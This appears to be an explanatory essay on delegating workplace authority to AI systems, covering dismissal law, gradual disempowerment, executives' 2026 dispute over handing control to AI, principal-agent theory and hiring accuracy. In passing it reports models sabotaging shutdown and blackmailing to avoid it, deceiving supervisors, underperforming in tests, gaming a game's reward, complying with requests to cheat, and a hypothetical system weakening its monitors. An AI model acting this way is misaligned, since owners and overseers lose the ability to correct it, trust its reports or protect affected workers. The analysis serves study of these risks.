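Of the four levels of authority, both SB 947 and the Platform Work Directive rule out the one where a system dismisses people on its own, and probably also the one where it dismisses them unless somebody vetoes the decision in time. Both still allow a system to propose a dismissal for a person to approve, but Article 22 can apply even then if the person approves nearly every proposal.

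### Biased managers and empty signatures

One objection is that people are biased too. Suppose supervisors wrongly dismiss eight pickers in every thousand and a system wrongly dismisses only five. An employer who insists on human decisions then dismisses three more people by mistake. Someone who believes that every worker is owed a human decision can reply that these extra mistakes are acceptable, but has to be willing to tell those three people so. The arguments above don't establish how many extra mistaken dismissals would be too many.

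A more practical reply is that software spreads a single bias much further. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case that Diez discusses, a man over forty applied without success for more than a hundred jobs through systems that used the same company's software. He alleges discrimination by age, race and disability, and a court has let the claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. A hundred separate recruiters might have been just as prejudiced on average, but probably not all in the same way, so he might have got through somewhere. But this uniformity also makes bias easier to prove. An investigator can submit the same application to a program with two different birth dates, but the test works less well on a manager who remembers the first application. The reply therefore supports testing the software at least as much as it supports leaving the choice to a manager.

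Critics also object that a supervisor can sign off on a decision without reviewing it. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted that SB 7 required a reviewer to look at other material but did not require them to overturn the system's output, and that lawmakers had dropped a right of appeal included in earlier versions. If the supervisor simply signs, the system has the real authority. This may be worse for everyone than open automation, because the supervisor takes the blame for a judgement she never made. Experiments are needed to establish how often reviewers catch errors. The laws differ in how they try to prevent supervisors from approving decisions without review.

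The test in the SCHUFA ruling is what actually happens to people with low scores, even if a human signs the decision. This is harder to evade than a signature requirement, but careful review of an accurate system can look much like automatic approval. If a system's proposals are right 95 times in 100, a perfect reviewer approves 95 of them and a reviewer who never opens a file approves all 100. An employer worried about the ruling might even encourage a few token overrides, which would lower the approval rate but make the decisions worse.

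California instead requires a reviewer to corroborate the system's output. The statute allows the reviewer to use either the data behind that output or other supporting information, and the list of other sources is optional. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers to expect a broader review that covers evaluations, personnel files, work product and witness interviews. Under the statute, though, the picker's supervisor could open the same log, confirm that her rate was below 90%, and sign without hearing about the heavy aisle. The picker would then receive a notice with someone to contact, but the law doesn't require that person to be the one who reviewed her case.

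## The case that delegated authority becomes hard to take back

The arguments about accuracy and about a worker's claim to a human decision consider one kind of decision at a time. Many AI safety researchers worry about the combined effect of delegating many kinds. An owner may have good reasons to let a system set the rota, then order stock, then propose warnings, then dismiss people. After several years, she may find that nobody in her firm could do this work if she wanted to take it back, even if the system has done nothing to keep its authority.

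### How one firm loses the way back

Managers first lose practice at making the decisions themselves. A warehouse supervisor who used to assess several struggling pickers a month now sees only the cases that the system passes on, and the people promoted after her have never made those assessments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the loss can begin before the system takes over, through a process called anticipatory disinvestment. Once a firm expects to automate a task, it has less reason to train people for it, and people have less reason to learn it. The warehouse may therefore run short of capable supervisors before its system is good enough to replace them, and the shortage is then a reason to rely on the system anyway.

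The firm rebuilds its records and routines around the software. Supervisors stop keeping notes on who can manage the heavy aisle, because the system works from scan times. It recalculates the rota every hour, which no person could do by hand. It also orders stock daily, so the warehouse keeps less in reserve. A supervisor who took over again would have to run a warehouse designed for software, and she would know less about the pickers than she used to.

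Suppose the system saves the owner $100,000 a year in managers' pay, and rebuilding human management would cost $250,000, or $50,000 a year spread over five years. Before delegating, she would refuse any system whose worse decisions cost her more than $100,000 a year. Afterwards, she does better to accept losses of up to $150,000 a year, because removing the system would also mean paying to rebuild. If its mistakes cost $130,000 a year, she should now keep it even though she should never have adopted it. Lost practice and new routines widen this gap by making rebuilding more expensive. She may not know about the $130,000, since the supervisors were the people most likely to notice it.

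Competition makes it harder for a firm to pause and rebuild. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind and may eventually be unable to compete. Copying a system takes only computing power, while training a new manager takes years. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because the deals close faster. A warehouse whose manager replies the next morning could then lose orders to one that replies in a second, even if the manager's replies are better. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that AI faced few equivalents of the rules that make human labour expensive, but California's SB 947 and the EU's platform rules have since put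 some limits on automated dismissal.

Eventually the staff who could have refused a bad order are gone as well. A manager who would object to a purge of union members protects the warehouse pickers only while the owner needs that manager. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about states. Leaders who try to seize power have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse, and AI systems that do the same work would remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and add that leaders may see this as an advantage, because an AI official would not build up a power base or challenge an order out of conviction. In a warehouse, the human official who challenges an order might be a finance manager who refuses to backdate an invoice.

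This last loss, of the people who could refuse, weakens everyone else in relation to the owner, whereas the loss of managers' skills weakens the owner in relation to her system. A perfectly obedient system makes the last loss worse, so an engineer could solve the owner's problem completely and leave the pickers more exposed than before.

### When every firm does the same

If only one warehouse gets into this position, the damage is limited, because its customers can go elsewhere and its owner can hire managers from other firms. Kulveit and colleagues consider what happens if most firms and governments do the same. They use the term "gradual disempowerment" for people losing their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, rather than in a sudden takeover. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner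 asked.

The argument starts from the observation that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. People earn money by working, and their spending largely determines what firms produce. They can also strike, boycott a company or avoid working in an industry they dislike. If AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, all of these forms of influence weaken together. A strike cannot stop a warehouse that runs without pickers, and a harmful industry can easily find AI workers.

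Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI firms to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have more money for lobbying. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but decide very little, and rapid growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food, and might not survive.

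This argument from incentives gives reasons to expect each step but no measurement of how strong the incentives are, and a reader could accept the account of the warehouse without believing the rest. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest what to measure, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount those systems spend unsupervised. They think laws requiring human oversight would help but would mostly be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it.

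### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Some people in the industry already considered the question settled. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who expected AI to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he could see no other. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and that he despised it. He published the lecture that month as *The Silent Consensus*, stating that the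 views were his own.

On 25 November the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to Mills's sources, some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning she describes applies the familiar case for delegation on a larger scale. It holds that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably prevents disasters better than any person. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview he said of decisions on which lives depend that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but elsewhere he expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that meant worse decisions. A spokesperson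 told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills contrasted these views with those of rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said "I want people to have the agency over the future".

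Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished between AI that governs a society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that having AI govern would be "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had used nearly the same words about a gradual handover earlier that month.

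Amodei called his view on giving AI more autonomy in tasks "mixed". According to a second article by Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he thinks that more autonomy is "clearly desirable in many cases", but that companies may need to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems too independently. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

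The named executives all say that AI should not govern, and they differ mainly over whether anyone's products reflect that. But an AI manager is hard to place on either side of Amodei's line, because dismissing a picker is both a task that software can complete from beginning to end and a use of power over someone who had no say in the matter. People who fear gradual disempowerment expect firms and officials to delegate tasks, each on its merits, until people can no longer steer the result, without anyone handing over government in one go.

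Amodei's own exception comes close to conceding this. Writing software is one of his examples of a task, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Yet he wants limits when that work produces the next AI systems, because their abilities could then grow faster than people can control. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) rejects the distinction for a different reason, arguing that building machines to replace people is already incompatible with democracy because nobody voted for it.

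### Whether owners could still take control

An owner who regrets delegating still owns the warehouse. She can cancel the system's contract and its company card, or close the building, and the courts will back her. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that even if human labour loses its value across the economy, some people will still own capital and earn a significant income from it. This objection disputes the conclusion that people lose control, but not the claims about skills and routines.

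Legal title preserves the owner's formal authority, but real authority also requires her to know what to do instead. She could ask another AI system for advice, as long as the first one did not choose it. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people who contribute little will not, by default, keep control of a competitive AI economy just because they own it. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. Legal title also does not help people who own very little, such as the picker.

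Boards' behaviour would help show how much control ownership gives them. If they overrule their AI systems on important matters and their firms avoid serious losses, ownership gives them as much control as the objection assumes. It gives them much less if they keep the right to overrule the systems but back down whenever they learn what losses that would cause.

Another objection to the claims about skills and routines is that firms bring work back in-house when outsourcing fails. A retailer that contracts out its payroll also loses its clerks and procedures, but it can hire new clerks if the contractor does badly. On this view, the $250,000 in the earlier example is just an unpleasant bill. The comparison works well for the first firms to delegate. But when work is outsourced, people at another company keep practising the skill, whereas automation may leave nobody practising it anywhere.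 If every warehouse stopped using supervisors' judgement ten years ago, there are no experienced supervisors to hire. The owner could switch to a different supplier's system, which might solve her problem but would not put people back in charge.

If the objection is right, then as delegation spreads, firms should still be able to take back a delegated task in ten years at about the same cost as now, and some should return to human managers. If the cost rises, or firms only ever replace one system with another, that would support the worry that delegated authority becomes hard to take back.

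Competition also hurts firms that delegate badly. A warehouse whose system dismisses good pickers must pay to replace them, and a rival with careful supervisors may take its customers. This counts against the claim that firms that delegate more will win. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a related assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while AI was still worse than a good manager, firms would feel little pressure to replace good managers. However, competition corrects only mistakes that cost a firm money, and only if they do so soon enough. It won't correct a system that treats pickers harshly but profitably. It may also fail to correct a system that causes a rare disaster, because the careful rival may have closed before the disaster happens.

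Ball offers some evidence that the process is slower than its believers expect. In the lecture that The Harvard Crimson reports, he said that anyone who held the silent consensus five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would have predicted much higher joblessness than there is. That is evidence against rapid replacement of workers, but it is weaker evidence about authority, since a warehouse can keep all its pickers while a system takes over every decision about them. Ball also said it would count against his view if autonomous AI companies started to beat human competitors, which Petersson of Andon Labs predicts they will. The clearest test would compare firms in the same trade. If firms that let systems decide grow faster and fail less often than firms that keep capable managers, the pressure to delegate is real, but if both do equally well, owners can keep their managers without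 falling behind.

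## How the principal-agent problem changes when the agent is an AI system

Owners who delegate to human managers have a few standard remedies for agency loss. They pay managers for results, monitor what they do, rely on their concern for their reputation, and dismiss the ones who fail. All of these remedies depend on something the manager wants or fears. It is unclear whether an AI manager wants or fears anything, so these remedies may not work on it.

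### Pay, monitoring, reputation and dismissal

Incentive pay has the most exact theory. Suppose the warehouse owner pays a human site manager a fixed salary plus a share, b, of measured output. A higher share makes him work harder, but output also depends on luck, such as a late lorry, and he dislikes an income that swings with luck. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, work out the best compromise. In the simplest case, where each unit of effort adds one dollar of output, it is

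b = 1/(1 + r c σ²)

Here r is the manager's aversion to risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes a burden to him, and σ² is the variance that luck adds to measured output. If the product of the three is 1, he should keep half of every extra dollar. If the variance then triples, he should keep only a quarter. The derivation assumes that he raises his effort to b/c, where the burden of one more unit equals what it earns him. The owner then chooses the share that leaves the two of them best off together, after allowing for the manager's effort and the risk he bears.

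That assumption fails for an AI manager. Software doesn't tire, so the only thing corresponding to c is a computing bill, which the owner pays herself. The software has no income of its own, so r has nothing to apply to. If someone sets r to zero anyway, the formula gives b = 1, which means giving the manager every extra dollar. This is sensible for a person who doesn't mind risk, but a system that doesn't value money will behave the same whether its share is 1 or 0.

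Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that a designer can in principle build a system with no motive to shirk, unlike most people, who dislike work. Nobody would then have to watch it for shirking. But they add that developers cannot be sure what goals a trained system is pursuing, so it may be harder to control than a person in other respects.

The owner therefore still has to monitor it, though for different faults. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economists' framework still fits AI agents, because they hold information their principals lack. An AI agent works from text that its supervisor may never have read. Its behaviour depends on a vast number of parameters that nobody can fully interpret, and the reasons it gives may be incomplete or composed after the fact. A log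 may show that at 14:02 the system moved a picker to the night shift, but not why.

Rauba and colleagues also cite experiments in which models pursued goals nobody had given them and deceived their supervisors. If such goals turn out to be common and stable, incentives might work after all, since an owner could offer or withhold whatever the system was pursuing. The evidence on stability is mixed, so for now an owner would be unwise to rely on incentives. Hadfield and Koh cite one study that found language models choose much as textbook economic agents would, and another that disputes whether their preferences are stable.

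Reputation disciplines a human manager because future employers will hear how he behaved. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the registered identities that would link them to a record, and might be able to erase or falsify the records they have. An update can also change a system's behaviour without changing its name. The vendor, however, does have a reputation and values money, so the owner could tie part of its fee to how many good pickers stay. The logic of incentive pay would then apply to the vendor much as it does to a site manager.

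Dismissal can't deter a system that has nothing to lose, but it still works as a repair, because switching the system off stops it from doing more harm. If a system does have goals that a shutdown would frustrate, the threat may even backfire. Hadfield and Koh mention safety tests from 2025 in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. (Theorists have a formal model, the off-switch game, of when a system would let its owner stop it.)

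### The gap moves into the objective

When an AI agent is neither lazy nor greedy, agency loss comes mainly from the difference between what the owner wants and what she has told the system to pursue. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already noticed that an agent who doesn't mind risk can still cause agency loss if the owner cannot measure what she values.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to an employment contract. The ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every possible action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee circumstances, drafting takes time, and some facts are impossible to prove to a court. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Objectives for AI systems have gaps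 for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard them as routine and largely unavoidable, rather than as a sign of careless design. In one case they describe, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets collecting points without finishing the race.

Human contracts have the same gaps, but law and custom fill many of them. A worker paid per box to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that appears in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if she broke it. A robot whose objective covers only boxes will ignore the vase.

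That example is partly out of date. Language models have learned from human writing that people object to broken vases, so an AI agent built on one would probably go around the vase. Fixed rules and trained predictors still lack this knowledge. General knowledge is also not enough for an AI agent, because the right answer depends on the situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that nobody would mind about the vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients. An owner who asks for lower labour costs in December takes a lot for granted about sick leave, notice and the picker who has been there for twenty years. A site manager who has worked for her for a decade knows most of these assumptions. An AI agent has to infer them, and may settle on what a typical owner would want rather than what she wants.

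A small calculation shows how much a gap can cost. Suppose the owner values each unit of output at 3 and each unit of staff retention at 4:

value = 3 × output + 4 × retention

A manager can divide one unit of effort between the two so long as the squares of the two amounts add up to 1. This gives diminishing returns, so a mixture achieves more in total than putting all the effort into either one. The best division is 0.6 on output and 0.8 on retention, which is worth 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. A system that measures only output puts all its effort there and produces a value of 3. Even though every figure the owner sees is accurate, she loses two-fifths of the possible value.

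The loss grows if the measure rewards actions that drive staff away. A system can raise output per paid hour by shortening breaks and cancelling training, but the pickers who quit as a result leave months later. Suppose this pushes effort in the direction (1, −0.5), so that each unit of output reduces retention by half a unit. One unit of effort then adds 0.89 to output and takes 0.45 from retention, which is worth only 0.9 of the possible 5. If each unit of output reduces retention by 0.75, the effort is worth nothing. Beyond that point, the owner loses more the harder the system works, and fatigue doesn't limit its effort.

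By the same arithmetic, if the owner adds retention to the measure but mistakenly weights it equally with output, the system divides its effort equally and achieves 4.95. Including the neglected goal at roughly the right weight matters far more than weighting it exactly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar suggestion, based on a solution that economists sometimes propose for incentive problems, which is to sell the firm to the agent so that he bears all the consequences of his choices. The equivalent for an AI system is an objective that includes wider results than its own task. For a system that tags photographs, they suggest including the size of the network, advertising revenue and bad publicity. A rota system's objective could similarly include resignations and complaints, though resignations come late and complaints are easy to discourage.

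Another remedy with human agents is to weaken the incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose care and courtesy matter greatly to the homeowner but are impossible to measure. The best contract pays him a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if he doesn't mind risk, because a bonus would draw all his attention to the deadline. This works because most people will do some work willingly, and without a bonus they will divide it as the homeowner asks. Scaling down an AI system's only objective has no such effect, because the action that maximises output also maximises one-tenth of output. Weakening one reward helps only if the objective includes another that conflicts with it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car that is rewarded less for speed, so that a weak and unreliable reward for considerate driving can still influence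 it.

Other parts of the theory apply better to AI systems. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions as a substitute for incentives, and expect firms to restrict workers most when performance is hard to measure. A clerk on a fixed salary should have less freedom to run private errands in working hours than a salesperson on commission. By the same reasoning, an owner who can't tell how well a system treats her staff should give it narrower permissions. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another. The system could then order the stock while a person looks after the pickers. The rota is harder to assign because it affects both output and which staff stay.

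### When the owner would rather not say

A vague objective may also suit the owner. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on people who delegate a task in which lying earns more money. In the basic version, participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for what to report after each roll, choosing a set of past reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

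About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75% were honest if they had to write the rule, 50% if they chose the training examples, and only 15% if they set the dial. The last figure includes only those who chose full accuracy, so even a slight move towards profit counted as cheating. The pattern still fits Köbis and colleagues' explanation that people cheat more when they can get a dishonest result without spelling out the dishonest act. The three ways of instructing the machine resemble fixed rules, trained predictors and goal-driven AI agents. An owner who tells a system to cut labour costs per order by a tenth could get the pickers with bad backs dismissed without ever writing that instruction. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case in which ride-sharing software with a profit target urged drivers to move elsewhere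 so that fares would rise.

In further experiments, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for significantly more of it from machines. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. Language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task. In a second task, where lying about income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, the models complied about 60% of the time. In that task, participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines, telling them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

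This evidence supports the earlier argument that human staff protect others by refusing bad orders. It also weakens the idea that a general code of ethics could provide the same protection. Most of the models still cheated in the die-roll task after being reminded that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The most effective safeguard was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each request. An owner who used such bans to protect her staff would have to foresee every kind of wrongdoing, and an owner who wanted the wrongdoing would leave the ban out.

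The compliance figures come from GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which have long since been replaced, so they are a poor guide to how current systems would behave. The findings about rules and dials should last longer because they concern what people ask for, and the machines in those experiments were simple programs. However, the stakes were a few cents. Delegation also doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegating made people more cooperative in a game where the whole group loses if its members contribute too little. That game tests generosity rather than honesty, so both results may be right.

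### Authority over the people who watch it

A system that only orders stock has little influence over the people who check its work, but one that also controls jobs and budgets can affect who does the checking, what they report and what resources they have.

Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion among people in a hierarchy has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of how the worker is doing. He can't forge it, but he can hide it, and the worker may pay him to do so. To prevent this, the owner has to offer the supervisor at least as much for reporting the evidence as the worker would pay him to hide it.

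Suppose the AI manager takes the place of the worker being monitored. A shift leader is supposed to tell the owner when the rota system makes mistakes, but the same system decides his $2,000 bonus and whether he works at Christmas. The owner would have to offer him more than $2,000 for an honest report. A worker who buys silence spends his own money, but the system would be spending the owner's, so she would be funding both the bonus and the reward meant to outweigh it. It is much cheaper to stop the system from deciding the bonus.

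The system doesn't need to plan any of this. Suppose ten shift leaders each see ten of its errors a month. Five of them report all ten and the other five report only four each, so the owner hears about 70 of the 100 errors. The system counts reported problems against a shift leader's performance, and over a year it replaces the five who report everything with people who also report only four. The owner now hears about 40 errors a month. The system makes as many errors as before but appears to have improved by 43%, and an owner who extends authority based on a good record might give it more.

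Staff also adapt. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied "influence activities", the time employees spend trying to sway the people who make decisions about them instead of doing their work. One of their remedies is to give managers less discretion, so that employees have less to lobby for. Pickers can't win over an AI manager with personal favours, but they will find out which data it uses. If it counts scans, they will leave the awkward items for someone else, and if it uses written comments, they will learn which phrases help. Each adjustment makes the data a little less informative, both for the system and for an owner who uses the same data to judge the system.

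Control of a budget gives the system more ways to look good. The system might schedule overtime just before each quarterly review, or pay for a dashboard that reports picking rates every minute but resignations only once a year. Human managers do such things too, which is one reason listed companies commonly have a committee of the board, rather than the managers, choose the outside auditor. Taking the same precaution with an AI manager would mean funding the pay and tools of the people who check it from a budget it cannot control.

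A system that can plan ahead could also affect what the owner learns first-hand. Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior can use her formal authority only if she knows enough to choose differently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield infer that such a system might have a reason to keep that knowledge from her, although they call their conclusions about strategic AI speculative. The rest of this reasoning comes from theories about people, and only observing working systems can show how often an AI manager weakens its own monitors.

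### Whose agent it is

As Cheong and colleagues' point about loyalty implies, the employer is rarely an AI manager's only principal, because the companies that develop and sell the system have their own interests. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls developers, platforms and advertisers "shadow principals" when their interests shape an AI agent that appears to serve only its user. Stocker and Lehr expect this influence to grow as AI agents visit websites in place of people, which gives advertisers less reason to pay for human attention and more reason to pay for influence over the agents.

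An AI system with a company card could order packaging from whichever supplier has an arrangement with the system's vendor. The owner would see a plausible price and explanation. Stocker and Lehr think that firms with more skill and data can protect themselves by building or customising their own systems. A small warehouse that buys a standard product can adjust little beyond the instructions it gives the system.

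The developer exerts some of its influence through limits that the employer can't change. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls the result "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates its judgement to a system whose limits another company has set. To measure how firm those limits are, Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas. In one of them, contamination at a food plant is within the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep monitoring it or halt production. Each model answered each question 50 times with no added pressure, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' returns, a looming bankruptcy and competition.

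Two of the models were the same Llama model before and after the training that developers use to make a model follow instructions and behave safely. It favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before this training and in 19 afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 20. Park then counted how often pressure reversed a model's majority answer in the dilemmas where that answer had initially been cautious.

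| Model | Cautious at first | Reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

Pressure never reversed either commercial model's answers on physical safety or honesty. The two models differed most on the welfare of outsiders, where pressure reversed GPT's answer in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. Park asked the Llama models to rank the interests of five groups. Training lowered the share of answers that put shareholders first from 69% to 28% and raised the share that put customers first from 8% to 42%.

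Whether this is a fault depends on whose interests are at stake. People who eat the plant's food benefit when talk of bankruptcy doesn't change the system's advice. But an owner who really faces bankruptcy may find that the system weighs the interests of her staff, customers and creditors the way another company trained it to. She can disregard the system if it only advises her, but if it decides alone, it will run her warehouse according to the developer's priorities.

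Park also suggests that an employer can predict how rigid a model will be from how consistently it answers at first. This held within the trained Llama model, which never changed its answer in the seven dilemmas where its first 50 answers were all the same. But GPT's initial answers were unanimous in all 20 dilemmas, and it still changed its answer in a quarter of cases, so an employer who wants to know how a system responds to pressure should test it under pressure. A model that gives cautious advice may also fail to refuse a dishonest instruction. Park's models gave advice against a background of pressure, whereas many of the instructions in Köbis and colleagues' experiments were explicit requests to lie, and the models mostly complied.

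### Many firms, one model

Any limit or mistake that the developer builds into a model reaches every employer that uses it. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one AI agent make correlated errors, which do not cancel out across firms as independent errors do. Their example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

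When employers' hiring errors are correlated, more of them fall on the same applicants, even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose a good picker applies to ten warehouses, each of which wrongly rejects 30% of good applicants. If the warehouses err independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If they all use one model with the same settings and she sends them all the same application, the chance is 30%. Good applicants receive an average of three wrong rejections out of ten in both cases, but in the second case all the wrong rejections go to people who are rejected by all ten warehouses. Real employers would be somewhere in between because they use different criteria and data. Hadfield and Koh give no measurements of how correlated such errors are.

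Budgets have the same weakness. A warehouse that orders too many fan heaters can normally sell some to a competitor that ordered too few. If a hundred warehouses rely on the same forecast and it is too high, they all have too many. Systems can also act alike in ways that benefit their owners at other people's expense. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory experiments and a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms set prices above the competitive level. Correlation also makes it less useful to have a second copy of the model check the first. The second copy can catch slips, but it probably won't detect a mistake that both are inclined to make.

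### What becomes easier

Software is in some respects easier to supervise than a person. A human supervisor can forget or embellish the reasons for a dismissal, but a system can keep the file it read and a record of every action it took. The owner can also rerun the decision, much as an investigator can test hiring software by changing a birth date. She can resubmit the picker's file with a different aisle and see whether the system still proposes dismissal. She can also submit the unchanged file a hundred times to measure how often the answer varies. Hadfield and Koh note that experiments on AI agents cost less than experiments on people and can be run on a much larger scale and with more realistic stakes.

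Identical copies also help a firm with many sites. If it has forty warehouses and finds that its system ignores the heavy aisle in one, it can expect the same fault in the other thirty-nine and correct them all at once. Teaching forty site managers the same lesson would take months, and some would forget it. Hadfield and Koh expect this advantage to favour large firms, because data from each site can improve the system at all the others.

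Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may also leave more evidence of wrongdoing. An owner who tells a manager in person to fire the union organisers leaves no record, but an instruction typed into a system may turn up in court. Their results suggest that the owner could avoid this by typing only a cost target, which would leave nothing incriminating in the log.

Replay is also limited, because it needs the same model version, inputs and settings, and a vendor may retire a version within months of the dismissal in question. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as it does at work. Rauba and colleagues give examples of models that deliberately underperform, which is some reason to doubt this. An owner can reduce that doubt by mixing replayed files with live ones. She depends on the vendor for the old version, so before she signs the contract she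 needs the vendor's promise to keep that version available.

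## How accurate and fair automated hiring is

An employer who lets software choose among applicants may be relying on any of three claims: that the software picks better workers than the average recruiter would, that it treats groups of applicants fairly, and that it can safely reject people without anyone reviewing the decision. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a tool could pick excellent workers while rejecting most women, and a lottery would treat every group alike without selecting for ability.

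### How to judge a hiring tool

The standard measure of accuracy is validity, the correlation between a score and later job performance. It is 0 if the scores don't help predict performance and 1 if they predict it exactly. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the warehouse and the owner has room for 100. If she chose at random, she would hire about 10 of the 100 best pickers. If she hired the 100 applicants with the highest scores, she would get about 21 of the best pickers with a validity of 0.28 and about 29 with a validity of 0.44, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

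*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of two ways to combine information about an applicant, such as test results and interview ratings. When human experts used their own judgement to combine the information, their predictions of job performance had a validity of about 0.28. Fixed formulas reached about 0.44, even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations.

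This finding is good evidence for fixed scoring formulas but weak evidence for language models. A formula gives each fact the same weight for every applicant, which is probably why formulas did better than the experts. A language model that reads two résumés and picks a winner forms an overall impression, much as the experts did, and nobody can write down how much weight it gave each fact. An employer could instead have the model extract facts, such as years of forklift experience, and score them with a formula. The finding supports that arrangement over asking the model who is best.

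An employer can check how well a score predicts job performance only among the people it hired, which distorts the result. If it hires the top fifth of applicants by a score whose true correlation with performance is 0.44, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.22, because their scores are all high. An equally predictive score that was not used to hire them can show a correlation of about 0.34 in the same group. A new tool can therefore look better than the old method even when it is no more accurate.

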